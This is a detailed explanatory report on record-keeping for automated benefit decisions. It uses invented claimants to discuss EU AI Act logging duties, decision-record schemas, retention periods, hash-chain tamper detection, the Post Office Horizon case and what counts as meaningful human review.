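The draft repeats the purposes in Article 12 and makes the provider responsible for working out which events to log. These can include changes in the accuracy of predictions or the quality of data. An event can also be an expected change that does not happen, so a provider could log a flagged claim that no official has opened after ten days. But under the draft's definition of traceability, it is providers and authorities who must be able to verify that the system was working within its intended purpose and as the version on the market should. A log could meet that definition without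 showing the cleaner why the software proposed a refusal.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 contains more of the technical detail. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that CEN builds on this work and adds the links to European law. Voting on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) ended on 10 February 2026, and by June it was a final draft. The European edition is planned for 14 June 2027 (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*).

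VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, says that the log in the international draft would include error messages, failed operations, recovery attempts, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Human interventions also trigger an entry. The summary mentions neither confidence scores nor thresholds. The table of contents in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the German edition, adds triggers relevant to doubtful cases, such as outlying inputs and inputs from outside the system's domain. A claim from someone with nine employers might set off one of these even if the model gave it a high confidence score.

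The international draft standard does not require a fixed log format, and the sample data structure in its annex is optional for providers. Two agencies could therefore follow the standard and still produce logs that an outside auditor could not easily compare.

### Ten questions for a decision record

Brandes starts from what a reader needs to do with a record. A decision record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the documents it cites can do four things: explain the decision, establish its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses by imagining a record that leaves one of them unanswered and asking what the reader could no longer do. The cleaner's record answers most of the ten, but not all:

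| Question, adapted from Brandes | Answer in the cleaner's record |
|---|---|
| What did somebody claim, and who claimed it? | Case identifier, which leads to the application |
| Why did the matter still need a decision? | Partly: reason for the flag |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Input data; evidence seen |
| Who or what decided? | Reviewer |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Rule version; reasons |
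| What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | Partly: final outcome, with no end date |
| What does the result not establish? | None |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | None |
| Can somebody repeat the decision, and which parts cannot be repeated? | Partly: inputs and versions |
| Where and on what grounds can somebody challenge it? | Partly: notice, with appeal instructions |

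Confidence scores are of limited use for the second question because they don't show why confidence was low. A score of 0.88 indicates uncertainty, but the cause might have been the second job, an unusual rent or a badly scanned page. If the software can identify the input that lowered the score, the log should include it in the reason for the flag.

The official could fill most of the other gaps in two sentences. The first would record that the award lasts until 28 February 2027, provided that income stays under 420 pounds a week and the tenancy continues. The second would record that the official checked the second job but not whether the cleaner has savings. That record would matter if another agency later treated the award as proof that somebody had checked all the cleaner's finances.

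Brandes also tested how many defects a computer can find in such records. Brandes started with three invented records, about a label in a dataset, an image for an advertising campaign and a change to a clinical trial's registration. Brandes then made 164 defective copies, each with a single fault, and checked them against a schema. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a record must have and the values they may contain.

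| Defect | Records | Rejected by the schema |
|---|---|---|
| A required section is missing | 51 | 51 |
| A field that answers one of the questions is empty | 60 | 0 |
| A field specific to the subject is missing | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts of the record contradict each other | 30 | 0 |

The schema also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the questions were empty. Brandes added three checks, for subject-specific fields, empty answers and contradictions, and the four checks together caught all 164 defects. Brandes designed both the defects and the checks, which makes this result less impressive, and the proportions would be different in an agency's real records. The test does show that a record can have every required section and still contain almost no information, so an agency should not treat a successful format check as evidence of good records.

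A false record passed all four checks. In the true version, one of the three people labelling an item had disagreed with the other two, and so had a piece of software. Brandes rewrote both as agreeing and described the decision as unanimous. The false record was complete and consistent, so an auditor could discover the change only by comparing it with the labelling platform's own log. This is another reason for the case system to record which documents officials open. If official 0417 wrote that the employer's letter had settled the matter, but the document system had no record of anyone opening the letter, an auditor would know to question the explanation.

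A wrong decision is easier to find if the record is honest. In another of the invented records, a change came before the trial began, but the system applied a rule for changes made after the start. This record also passed the checks, but it contained the rule and both dates, so a reader could apply the rule again and see the mistake. The appeal over the warehouse worker's January income succeeded in the same way.

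Brandes found similar weaknesses in real records. Online platforms in the EU must explain why they restrict content, and they submit these explanations to a public database. Brandes took one from each of 25 platforms, had a language model grade them and checked the grades. In 18 of the 25, the platform gave no free-text explanation of why the item broke the rule, although the database has a field for it. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another admitted that it had copied the decision date into a different field so that it could upload the statement.

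A benefits agency that makes the reasons field compulsory may get "income too high" thousands of times. A computer can at least find identical wording across records so that an auditor can read those cases. The study does not measure whether people who read fuller records understand or challenge decisions better, and its three main examples concern things rather than people. It gives stronger evidence that compulsory fields lead to uninformative answers than that these ten questions are the right ones.

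### Joining records from several systems

The cleaner's record would combine data from several programs. The income model stores the score, the rules engine stores the 420-pound limit, and the case system stores the official's decision. If each program uses its own case numbers, someone hearing an appeal may find a score of 0.88 in one log and an award in another, with no reliable way to tell that they belong to the same case.

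Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes a common format for this problem. A review of more than 25 existing formats found none that covered machine learning, rules, links between systems and human oversight together. The proposed Decision Event Schema puts all of them in one record under one identifier. It has six groups of fields:

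- the context, which includes the inputs with their sources and versions
- the logic, which includes the model, the rules, the score and the output
- the boundaries, which show what other systems contributed
- the quality indicators, such as missing data and the level of risk
- the override, with the original output, the new one, the official and the reasons
- the times, with a sequence number and data for detecting alterations.

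When new facts emerge, such as the cleaner's new start date, the agency adds them in a linked record and leaves the original unchanged.

Only ten fields are compulsory for every decision, including the identifier, the time, the output and whether an override occurred, but not the score. The full format includes the score and any thresholds that the case breached, but has no separate field for the threshold in force. An unflagged claim breaches no threshold, so its record could leave out the threshold used to decide that no official would see it. Agencies can add their own fields, and a field for the threshold in force is worth adding.

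When an official overrides the software, the record must contain the official's identifier and reasons, along with the original and new outputs. But if the agency counts only disagreements as overrides, an official who confirms a refusal may leave neither a name nor a reason. Claimants need the reasons at least as much when an official confirms a refusal as when an official overturns one. The format's list of override types includes approval, so an agency can record confirmations as well.

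Solozobov offers three levels of detail, because some systems make thousands of decisions a second. A lightweight record takes up about 200 to 500 bytes, an intermediate one 2 to 5 kilobytes, and a full one 5 to 20 kilobytes. The intermediate level is meant for cases such as those with low scores, and the full level for the most serious or unusual cases. If the invented agency followed this pattern, it could keep a detailed record of each of its 10,000 flagged claims and only a lightweight record, without the inputs, of each of the other 90,000. The applicant refused with a score of 0.97 would be among the 90,000, so an auditor would not find the holiday pay in the record. Solozobov recommends at least the intermediate level, which includes the inputs, for every decision by a high-risk system under the AI Act.

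*Decision Trace Schema* describes Article 12 as requiring tamper-resistant logs, but the article does not mention tampering. It also links the article's purpose of identifying risks to confidence scores and threshold alerts, a sensible design choice that the article does not require. Solozobov acknowledges that the schema cannot explain how a machine-learning model arrived at an output. For the income model, it would record the wages entered, the refusal and the score of 0.88, but not how the model weighed the two jobs. Solozobov estimates the format's speed from published tests of other systems and does not report a trial in a public agency.

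### What fuller records cost

An agency of this size should have little trouble storing full records. Even if each record needed 20 kilobytes, 100,000 claims a year would take up 2 gigabytes, not counting scanned documents. By Solozobov's most cautious estimate, a system could write about three full records a second, so a day's 400 claims would take a little over two minutes to log.

Staff time is more expensive. Suppose that writing proper reasons adds three minutes to a review, at a cost of 2 pounds. For 10,000 flagged claims a year, that comes to 500 hours and 20,000 pounds. If each wrong decision costs 400 pounds, the agency would recover this money by avoiding 50 mistakes a year. Writing reasons would also raise the cost of a review from 20 pounds to 22, which lowers the threshold from 0.93 to 0.925 in the formula for balancing reviews against errors. Neither Brandes nor Solozobov tested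 whether fuller records prevent mistakes, so the agency would have to measure this itself.

Privacy is the more serious objection, but it applies to some fields more than others. The threshold and the software version reveal nothing about the cleaner's life, and the score reveals very little. The inputs, the evidence and the reasons can reveal a great deal, including illness, debt or a violent partner. The agency can limit this by recording the facts that affected the decision and referring to the documents for the rest. In the cleaner's record, for example, the reasons include when the job ended but not why, even if the employer's letter gives both.

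Solozobov suggests replacing personal details with hashes, which are strings of characters that a program calculates from the data. Anyone who has the original data can recalculate the hash to check that nothing has changed. But a person hearing an appeal cannot read a wage of 105 pounds from a hash, so the agency would still have to keep the original. Hashes also protect simple figures poorly. There are so few plausible weekly wages that an intruder could calculate the hash of each one and look for a match, unless the program mixes in a secret value.

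Officials have privacy interests as well. A log of every document they open, with times, could be used to rank them by speed, and some would respond by opening every document for a few seconds. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records. Recording a staff number instead of a name exposes officials less, as long as an investigator can still find out who made a decision.

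Brandes argues that a simple event log is enough when nothing about a case was unsettled. This does not justify keeping minimal records of unflagged claims, because a high score does not settle a claim, as the unnoticed holiday-pay mistake shows. The agency should keep the inputs, versions, score, threshold, output and notice for these claims too. It still avoids the most expensive part of the record, since no official has to write reasons.

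Some audits require information that was not needed to make the decision. To find out whether the software wrongly refuses seasonal workers more often than other claimants, an auditor has to know which claimants are seasonal workers. Similar checks for ethnicity or disability require much more sensitive information. The agency can keep such details in a separate file, linked to the log by the case identifier and open only to auditors, so that the officials who decide claims never see them.

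## How long logs are kept and how they are protected from alteration

The applicant whose refusal had a score of 0.97 might learn of the holiday-pay mistake only a year later, from an adviser who reads the payslips. By then the agency may have lawfully deleted its record of the decision.

### The six-month minimum in the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 sets this duty for providers (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu), and Article 26(6) sets it for deployers (text from the European Commission's site).

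Article 26(6) requires public and private deployers alike to keep logs for at least six months. Some websites wrongly give public authorities a minimum of one year. One of them, Agent Liability EU, a site about liability for AI agents, cites Article 26(5), which deals with monitoring and incident reports. The amending regulation of July 2026, available in full on EUR-Lex (the EU's online collection of its laws), did not change Article 19 or Article 26.

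An agency that deletes its logs after six months can still break the rule, because the retention period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose. The Act leaves the choice of period to the agency, but six months is hard to defend if people can challenge a benefit decision for more than a year.

### Deadlines and schedules

In the UK, a person has one month to appeal against a refusal of housing benefit, and the normal limit for a late appeal is 13 months. A council can at any time correct a decision caused by an official error. Under the Limitation Act 1980, people in England and Wales have six years to start most claims for damages. A log kept for six months therefore covers the ordinary appeal period, but less than half of the period for late appeals and a twelfth of the period for most damages claims. Audits can come even later, as when Michigan reviewed its wrongful fraud findings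 years after the decisions.

Agencies' own retention periods are mostly longer than six months. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) keeps documents for 24 months if they influence a benefit decision, and for four weeks if they are ephemeral, such as cover sheets and general enquiries. An earlier DWP guide counted the 24 months from the end of the department's "live interest" in the claim, which includes the time the claim is active and any later work on fraud or overpayments. The period could therefore start within weeks for someone whose application fails, but would start only after ten years for someone who receives a benefit for that long.

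Confidence scores are hard to classify under this division. The score of 0.97 influenced the decision because it meant that no official reviewed the refusal. The cleaner's score of 0.88 only put the claim in a queue, so a records manager could reasonably treat it as workflow data and delete it after four weeks. An auditor would then have scores for the unflagged cases but not the flagged ones. The agency should explicitly classify the score, the threshold and the reason for the flag as part of the decision.

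Retention periods often have more to do with the agency's finances than with claimants. DWP's *Customer Records Retention Schedule* (2026) sets a period of six years after the end of the financial year for data in the benefit payment systems. Records of Access to Work, a scheme that helps disabled people in employment, are kept for 36 or 84 months because awards run for three years and auditors need to check the payments. A 2024 DWP schedule, since replaced, covered a service that matches data to find over- and underpayments. It set a period of 18 months after each action ended for the service's records and gave end-of-year reporting as the reason.

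Councils administer housing benefit and set their own retention periods. Dover District Council's *PS1 Retention Schedule Benefits Feb 2025* (2025) sets a period of three months for paper application forms, because staff scan them, and six years plus the current year for online notices of changed circumstances. If scanning changed a 3 to an 8, nobody could check the original form after the three months had passed.

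Section 6 of Canada's Privacy Act, in an archived copy of the Consolidated Statutes of Canada, requires government institutions to keep personal information after using it for an administrative purpose, so that the person has a reasonable opportunity to obtain it. Justice Canada's *Privacy Regulations* set the minimum at two years after the last such use, unless the person consents to earlier disposal. If an official consults the file for an appeal, the two years start again. The rule covers only personal information, which does not include a threshold of 0.90 or a model's version number, so a department could comply and still be unable to explain why it did not flag a case.

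### What national archives require

Public-records laws often prohibit agencies from destroying records without permission. According to the New Zealand Government's guidance, these laws apply equally to records made with AI, and a record is judged by its function, purpose and value.

In August 2026, the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) issued *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under this guidance, an AI output becomes a federal record if, for example, an agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business. The agency may then destroy the output only under the approved schedule that would apply if a person had written it.

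Audit trails have weaker protection. A trail kept only in the AI system is not automatically a federal record, but it becomes one if the agency captures it for an investigation. The trail for an unflagged decision could therefore be lost, because the supplier might delete it before an investigation starts. An agency could avoid this problem by routinely copying the trail into each claimant's file.

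NARA also lets agencies destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create another record, as soon as the later record exists. Treating a proposed refusal as intermediary once an official has issued an award would be a poor reading of this rule for benefit decisions, because the same guidance requires records policies to protect the legal rights of the people affected. Ordinary commercial AI software is not a federal record, so this guidance, unlike Canada's directive, gives an agency no reason to keep old versions of a product it licenses.

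Australia's guidance is closer to what an appeal needs. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* tells agencies to capture the output and its metadata whenever an AI system makes or recommends an individual decision. Agencies may also need to keep the prompts, inputs and decision criteria, and they should keep more the more they rely on the system. If an agency cannot keep the inputs it needs as evidence, it should consider whether AI is appropriate for the task. Agencies may destroy low-value drafts, such as a rough transcript of a routine meeting. RIMPA (2025), a professional body for records managers, reported the guidance as an update in June of that year.

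### A refusal that the applicant challenges after 14 months

Suppose the software issued the refusal with the score of 0.97 on 2 March 2026 and the rules above applied to the invented agency from that day.

| Date | Time since the refusal | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2026 | 4 weeks | DWP period for ephemeral records ends |
| 2 April 2026 | 1 month | Ordinary time for an appeal ends |
| 2 September 2026 | 6 months | AI Act minimum ends |
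| 2 April 2027 | 13 months | Time for a late appeal normally ends |
| 4 May 2027 | 14 months | Applicant asks the agency to correct an official error |
| 2 March 2028 | 24 months | DWP period for supporting records and Canadian minimum end |
| 2 March 2032 | 6 years | Time for most damages claims ends |

The table assumes that the agency's interest in the claim ended with the refusal and that nobody used the file again. What the official finds in May 2027 depends on which rule the agency followed:

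| Rule | What survives |
|---|---|
| AI Act, bare minimum | Possibly nothing from the log; the agency could have deleted it eight months earlier |
| DWP, supporting records | The payslips, the tax record and anything else that influenced the decision |
| Canada, personal information | The facts about the applicant that the agency used, but not necessarily the threshold or the software version |
| United States, federal records | Whatever the schedule for benefit decisions covers; perhaps not the audit trail |
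| Australia, AI guidance | The output and its metadata, and probably the inputs, if the schedule for such decisions runs that long |

This applicant could win even with an empty log, because the payslips show the holiday pay and an official could recalculate the income. But without the logged inputs and software version, the agency could not tell whether the mistake came from the tax record, the model or a typing error, so it could not look for other people with the same problem.

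Formal retention periods do not always predict which records an agency can find. On rightsnet (2019), a forum for welfare rights advisers, one adviser wrote that the DWP usually reported destroying paper records after 14 months but could still produce screen prints of computer records from many years before. According to RIMPA (2026), only 34% of Australian agencies promptly destroy temporary records when the retention period ends. Legal holds, tight budgets or poor management may explain the delays, which can help claimants who need older records, though claimants cannot count on them.

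### The duty to delete

The GDPR prohibits organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, notes that "longer than necessary" is hard to quantify, and that the AI Act's six-month minimum gives organisations a clear legal reason to keep logs for at least that long. After that, an agency needs another good reason, such as an appeal deadline. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed for a legal claim. The chance that the data might prove useful is not enough. As Social Security Scotland's *Retention and Disposal Policy* explains, a benefits agency must be able to give evidence of its decisions without keeping personal data longer than the law allows.

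Early deletion can make an audit impossible. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) mentions a British police force that deleted the images of people its face recognition system had not matched. This protected the privacy of passers-by but made it harder to check whether the system was fair.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act creates a similar conflict. It allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data when the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If the invented agency used such data in 2028 to find that its model wrongly refused members of one ethnic group more often, and then fixed the model, an auditor in 2030 could not repeat the test. The agency should therefore keep the method, the totals for each group and the error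 rates, in a form that does not identify anyone.

### Keeping less for longer

The simplest compromise is to keep the decision record and delete most of the material behind it. A hospital cleaner's bank statements may run to 60 pages and show every purchase for a year, although the agency needed only two wage figures. The agency could copy those figures into the record, note the page and date they came from, and delete the statements once the time for an appeal has passed. After that, nobody can check whether the software copied the figures correctly. If the agency knows its text-recognition software often misreads such pages, it should keep the scans for longer.

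Pseudonymisation is a second option. The agency replaces the name, address and case number with a code and stores the key that links codes to people separately, under stricter access rules. An auditor can then compare scores with results without learning whose claims they were, and the agency can still use the key if somebody sues. Pseudonymised data remain personal data under the GDPR, so the agency must still delete them eventually. In a small town, an exact income, rent and application date may also be enough to identify a person. Rounding these figures reduces the risk, but nobody can then rerun the decision.

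Threshold histories, prompts and software versions contain little or no personal data, so the GDPR gives an agency hardly any reason to delete them. Their retention period should start when the agency last uses them. If an agency last uses income model 4.2 to decide a claim in December 2027, and people have six years to sue, it should keep the model until December 2033.

When a challenge begins, the agency should put a hold on deleting anything the challenge may concern, including the supplier's logs and the threshold history as well as the person's file. Under Canada's rules, once somebody requests access to personal information, the institution must keep it until the person has had the opportunity to exercise all their rights under the Act. The GDPR also lets people ask an organisation to preserve data that it no longer needs but that they need for a legal claim. Other holds cover many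 cases at once. The National Archives of Australia's *Records authorities* page directs agencies to current "disposal freezes", and the amended AI Act lets the EU's AI Office order the operators it supervises to retain data and documents.

A hold cannot restore deleted records. If the invented agency deleted everything after six months, a hold in May 2027 would preserve nothing about the March 2026 refusal. The ordinary retention period must therefore outlast the deadline for a challenge, with some margin for requests that arrive on the last day. A workable schedule for this agency would keep full decision records for two years after the last decision on a claim, and a shorter, pseudonymised version for six years. Official errors discovered after that would be harder to correct, but keeping every claimant's income and family details forever would be difficult to justify under the GDPR.

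### How a hash chain reveals a change

A record kept for six years could be altered at any point in that time. The National Archives of Australia tells agencies to protect AI records from tampering, and NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping* describes the same duty under state law. The AI Act's article on logging does not mention protection from tampering, but Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that a log has little value as evidence if someone could have changed it unnoticed.

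Access controls are the first defence. The agency can store the log so that staff can add entries but not edit them, and give control of the storage to people who do not decide claims. But somebody usually has administrator rights and could still alter entries, so the agency also needs a way to detect changes.

A hash chain can reveal whether a log has been altered. A hash is a string that a program calculates from a log entry, and any change to the entry almost certainly changes the hash. In a chain, the program calculates each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash together. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose results have 64 characters. A toy version that can be checked by hand multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds a number from the new entry, and keeps the last three digits.

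This example uses three entries from the cleaner's record: the proposed refusal with a score of 0.88, the award of 72 pounds a week, and the correction of the start date to 23 February. The numbers 88, 72 and 23 represent these entries, and the chain starts from 100.

1. For the refusal, 7 × 100 + 88 = 788, so the first hash is 788.
2. For the award, 7 × 788 + 72 = 5,588, so the second hash is 588.
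3. For the correction, 7 × 588 + 23 = 4,139, so the third hash is 139.

That evening the agency sends the last hash, 139, to an outside body such as the appeals tribunal. A year later, somebody working for the supplier changes the score from 0.88 to 0.58, so that the software seems to have had serious doubts about a refusal that turned out to be wrong. An auditor recalculates the chain:

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
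|---|---|---|
| Proposed refusal | 788 | 758 |
| Award | 588 | 378 |
| Corrected start date | 139 | 669 |

The last hash is now 669 instead of 139, so the auditor knows that somebody has changed the log. If the agency's stored hashes are intact, the first mismatch also shows where the log was changed.

The outside copy is essential because a person with full control of the log could change the score and replace all three hashes with 758, 378 and 669. The log would then be consistent, and only the tribunal's copy of 139 would reveal the change. Help Net Security's article recommends that the program sign each entry with a secret key stored outside the monitored system, and that the agency keep the receipts where that system cannot access them. Its author, who develops a tool for this purpose, believes that any such design would satisfy the aim of the AI Act's logging article, but this remains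 an opinion until the European logging standard is final.

The toy function is much too weak for real use, because a forger could change the score to 0.89 and the award to 65 pounds without changing the second hash (588) or the last one (139). Nobody has published a way to find two different inputs that give the same SHA-256 hash.

### How a Merkle tree checks one entry among thousands

To check the first entry in a long chain against the final hash, an auditor needs data from every later entry. This is slow, and a claimant checking one decision could not be given other people's records. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, solves this problem by combining hashes in pairs.

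With the same toy function, the program first calculates a separate hash for each entry, starting from 100 each time. The results are 788 for the refusal, 772 for the award and 723 for the corrected start date. It then combines neighbours by multiplying the left hash by 7, adding the right one and keeping the last three digits:

1. The first two entries give 7 × 788 + 772 = 6,288, so their joint hash is 288.
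2. The third entry has no partner and moves up a level. Combining it with the pair gives 7 × 288 + 723 = 2,739, so the top hash, called the root, is 739.

The agency sends the root to the tribunal. If the cleaner later wants to check the entry with the score of 0.88, the agency supplies that entry and two other numbers, 772 and 723. The cleaner's adviser calculates 788, then 288, then 739, and the last number matches the tribunal's copy of the root. If the entry contained a score of 0.58, the calculation would give 758, then 78, then 269, and the adviser would know that the entry was not the original.

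The saving grows with the size of the log. For 100,000 entries, the adviser would need only 17 other hashes, because doubling one 17 times gives more than 100,000. Those hashes reveal nothing useful about other claimants if the program mixes a random secret into each entry before hashing it. Web browsers already rely on public logs with this structure to detect fraudulent website security certificates.

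A Merkle tree also lets an agency delete entries without losing tamper protection. When an entry's retention period ends, the agency can delete it and its random secret but keep its hash. The root still matches the tribunal's copy, so auditors can check the remaining entries, and nobody can recover the deleted wage from its hash. The agency should log each deletion, with its date and the rule that required it, so that auditors can tell routine disposal from the removal of awkward evidence.

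### False entries and missing entries

Neither method can show that an entry was true when written. If official 0417 recorded reading a letter that nobody had opened, the chain would preserve that false entry as securely as a true one. Similarly, a false record passed all four of Brandes's checks.

Omissions are even harder to find. Suppose another official had opened the cleaner's claim on 3 March, seen that the refusal was wrong, and closed the file without acting. If the case system had not recorded this, the hashes would still be 788, 588 and 139, and every check would succeed. Brandes cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that a log written only by the organisation under audit cannot prove that nothing is missing.

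An agency can reduce this problem by comparing the log with records that the same people do not control. If the application website issues a numbered receipt to every applicant and the printing contractor counts the letters it sends, an auditor can check that each application and each letter has a matching entry. An applicant whose receipt number is missing from the log has strong evidence of a gap. This comparison catches missing claims, but not a missing step within a claim, such as the official opening and closing the file.

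A hash also proves little about when something happened. An official could write an entry in June and date it 4 March. If the tribunal received a new hash every evening, its copies of the hashes would show that the entry was not in the log before June. If it received one only once a year, the false date would probably go unnoticed.

### How record-keeping changes what staff do

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisations, and 50 of those called the changes positive. About 22% said employees had changed their behaviour. One respondent said colleagues took documentation more seriously, and another described more careful handling of customers' details.

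Resistance was about as common, with 23 of the 100 respondents reporting that employees had tried to evade record-keeping or push back against it. One reason may be that organisations also use the records to watch their staff. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. Some described colleagues who became less active, less focused or depressed, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

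There is less evidence of falsified records than later summaries suggest. Brandes reports that some respondents described colleagues falsifying records, but Chappidi and colleagues only list falsification among the things employees may do. The closest case in the survey is one respondent's account of people changing large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. A hash chain is well suited to detecting this, since both sets of changes would appear as new entries. It would not help if an official had entered false, favorable information in the first place.

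The respondents came from an online research platform, had experience in software development and mostly worked in fields such as commerce and finance. They described what they had noticed, and nobody checked their accounts against actual logs. The survey is therefore good reason to expect some evasion in a benefits agency, but not a rate of 23% among officials. An agency could weaken one motive for evasion by promising not to use the audit log to rank officials by speed, and by limiting managers' access to the log so that the promise is harder to break.

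One respondent misunderstood the retention rules, believing that the GDPR and other laws "require endless retention of business activity records". The GDPR requires nearly the opposite for personal data.

### When the supplier holds the log

A complete, unaltered log does not help people who cannot obtain it. Fujitsu built and ran Horizon, an accounting system for the British Post Office. Horizon did not use machine learning, but the Post Office treated its figures as proof against individuals. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, who ran the branch under contract, and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 subpostmasters were prosecuted, most of them by the Post Office itself.

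A subpostmaster who suspected a computer error could view past transactions on the branch terminal for only 42 days, later 60. Fujitsu held the fuller audit data for years, but subpostmasters could not search them. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for extracts, but its contract limited how many it could request each year without paying more. English courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and much of that evidence was in data the accused could not see.

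More than 500 subpostmasters sued in *Bates v Post Office*. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. In many of the cases, the court saw no sign that anyone had obtained the audit data for the original prosecution.

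Solving this problem would have required a log that recorded who actually entered each transaction and that someone outside Fujitsu could read. Longer retention would not have helped, since Fujitsu had kept the data. Nor would a hash chain, which records a transaction that a supplier's employee inserts through an authorised route like any other. If the entry carries the branch's identifier, it seems to come from the subpostmaster.

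Agencies that rent AI software over the internet risk a similar arrangement. The AI Act obliges a deployer to keep only the logs under its own control, so an agency may have no logs to keep if its supplier holds them all. The supplier must keep them for six months under Article 19. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, but claimants cannot do so directly. The authority must request the documentation from the provider or deployer if necessary.

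The agency can avoid much of this when it signs the contract. It can require the supplier to deliver a copy of every log entry each day, to record its staff's access under their own names, and to give all remaining logs to the agency when the contract ends. It should also refuse any charge or yearly limit on extracts for appeals and trials.

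## How officials review a flagged case

A complete log held by the agency itself is of little use if the officials named in it barely looked at the cases. At the hypothetical agency, the assumed cost of 20 pounds per review covers about half an hour of an official's time, so the 40 claims the software flags each day keep three officials busy.

### A school cook's claim, step by step

On Monday 8 June 2026, a school cook applies for housing benefit. The cook earns 400 pounds a week, and the bank statements also show 60 pounds a week from a brother. The software counts both as income, which puts the total at 460 pounds against a limit of 420, and proposes a refusal with a score of 0.81.

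The case system assigns the claim at random to an official who is trained in the income rules and has the power to award or refuse it. It skips anyone who knows the cook or has already decided part of the claim. If officials could choose their own cases, some would take the simple ones, and nobody could fairly compare one official's results with another's. Claims from people facing eviction go to the front of the queue.

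The official first sees the application, payslips and bank statements, but not the proposed refusal or its score. After reading them, the official enters a preliminary view that the cook probably qualifies but the brother's payments need an explanation. The system saves this entry with the time and only then displays the proposed refusal, its score and the reason for the flag.

Next, the official looks for the missing fact. The cook explains by phone that the brother is repaying a loan, which does not count as income under the agency's rules, and the official asks for a copy of the loan agreement by Friday. English public law requires this kind of effort. Under the Tameside duty, named after a 1976 House of Lords case, a public body must take reasonable steps to find out the facts it needs. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) examines how this duty applies to officials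 who act on AI recommendations. An official can also question an employer or a landlord, but should ask only what could change the decision, since every question delays the payment.

When the loan agreement arrives on Thursday, the official overrides the software and awards the benefit. The official also reports the mistake to the team that runs the software, because the software may be counting other people's loan repayments as income. This override needs no manager's signature, but some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Where confirmations need neither, agreeing with the software is easier.

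Finally, the official writes down the preliminary view, the phone call, the document, the rule and the reason: "60 pounds a week is repayment of a loan (agreement of 3 May 2025), so income is 400 pounds." An official who confirmed the refusal would have to fill in the same fields.

### Which reviews count in law

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* does not define that phrase, but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count.

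Under the ICO's draft guidance, a reviewer must have training and authority, review at the right time, and take into account the data and factors behind every decision. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as review. In the draft's example of a review that does count, a manager examines the records of an automatic clocking-in system before deciding whether to warn an employee about lateness.

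The cook's review would probably pass this test. An official who saw only the words "refuse, 0.81" and a button to confirm would probably fail it, even with full legal power to award the benefit. The guidance may still change, because the ICO is consulting on the draft and will use it to inform a statutory code, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

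An agency has a reason to describe even a weak review as meaningful, because the specific safeguards in Article 22C do not apply when a review counts as meaningful. Huq points out that this exemption holds even if AI materially influences the outcome. A later review at the claimant's request does not change the decision's classification. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this later review "human intervention" and distinguishes it from involvement before the decision.

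Article 14 of the EU AI Act works differently. It will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
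- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The article does not generally require a person to review each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A benefits system could have every feature in the list and still issue 90,000 decisions a year that no official sees, if data protection law permits it. The British test, by contrast, applies to each decision separately and depends on what the official did.

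### When Oregon requires a review log

Agencies differ on how much of this an official should write down. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) requires each proposed use of AI to have clear rules on what staff must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. It requires a log of the reviewer and the content reviewed, and any later check of that log, only "if deemed appropriate".

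In many cases, Oregon accepts an approval that staff already give, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, and sees no need for a separate audit trail. For low-risk internal work, the reviewer scans the output and checks the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates and amounts. Before releasing the output, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me".

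This is sensible for a meeting summary. For the cook's claim, a closed ticket would show who made the decision and when, but not whether that person had noticed the brother's payments. Oregon requires more detailed review rules and concrete safeguards for higher-risk uses, but does not specify that these must include a log. An agency that decides benefits should treat the log as compulsory.

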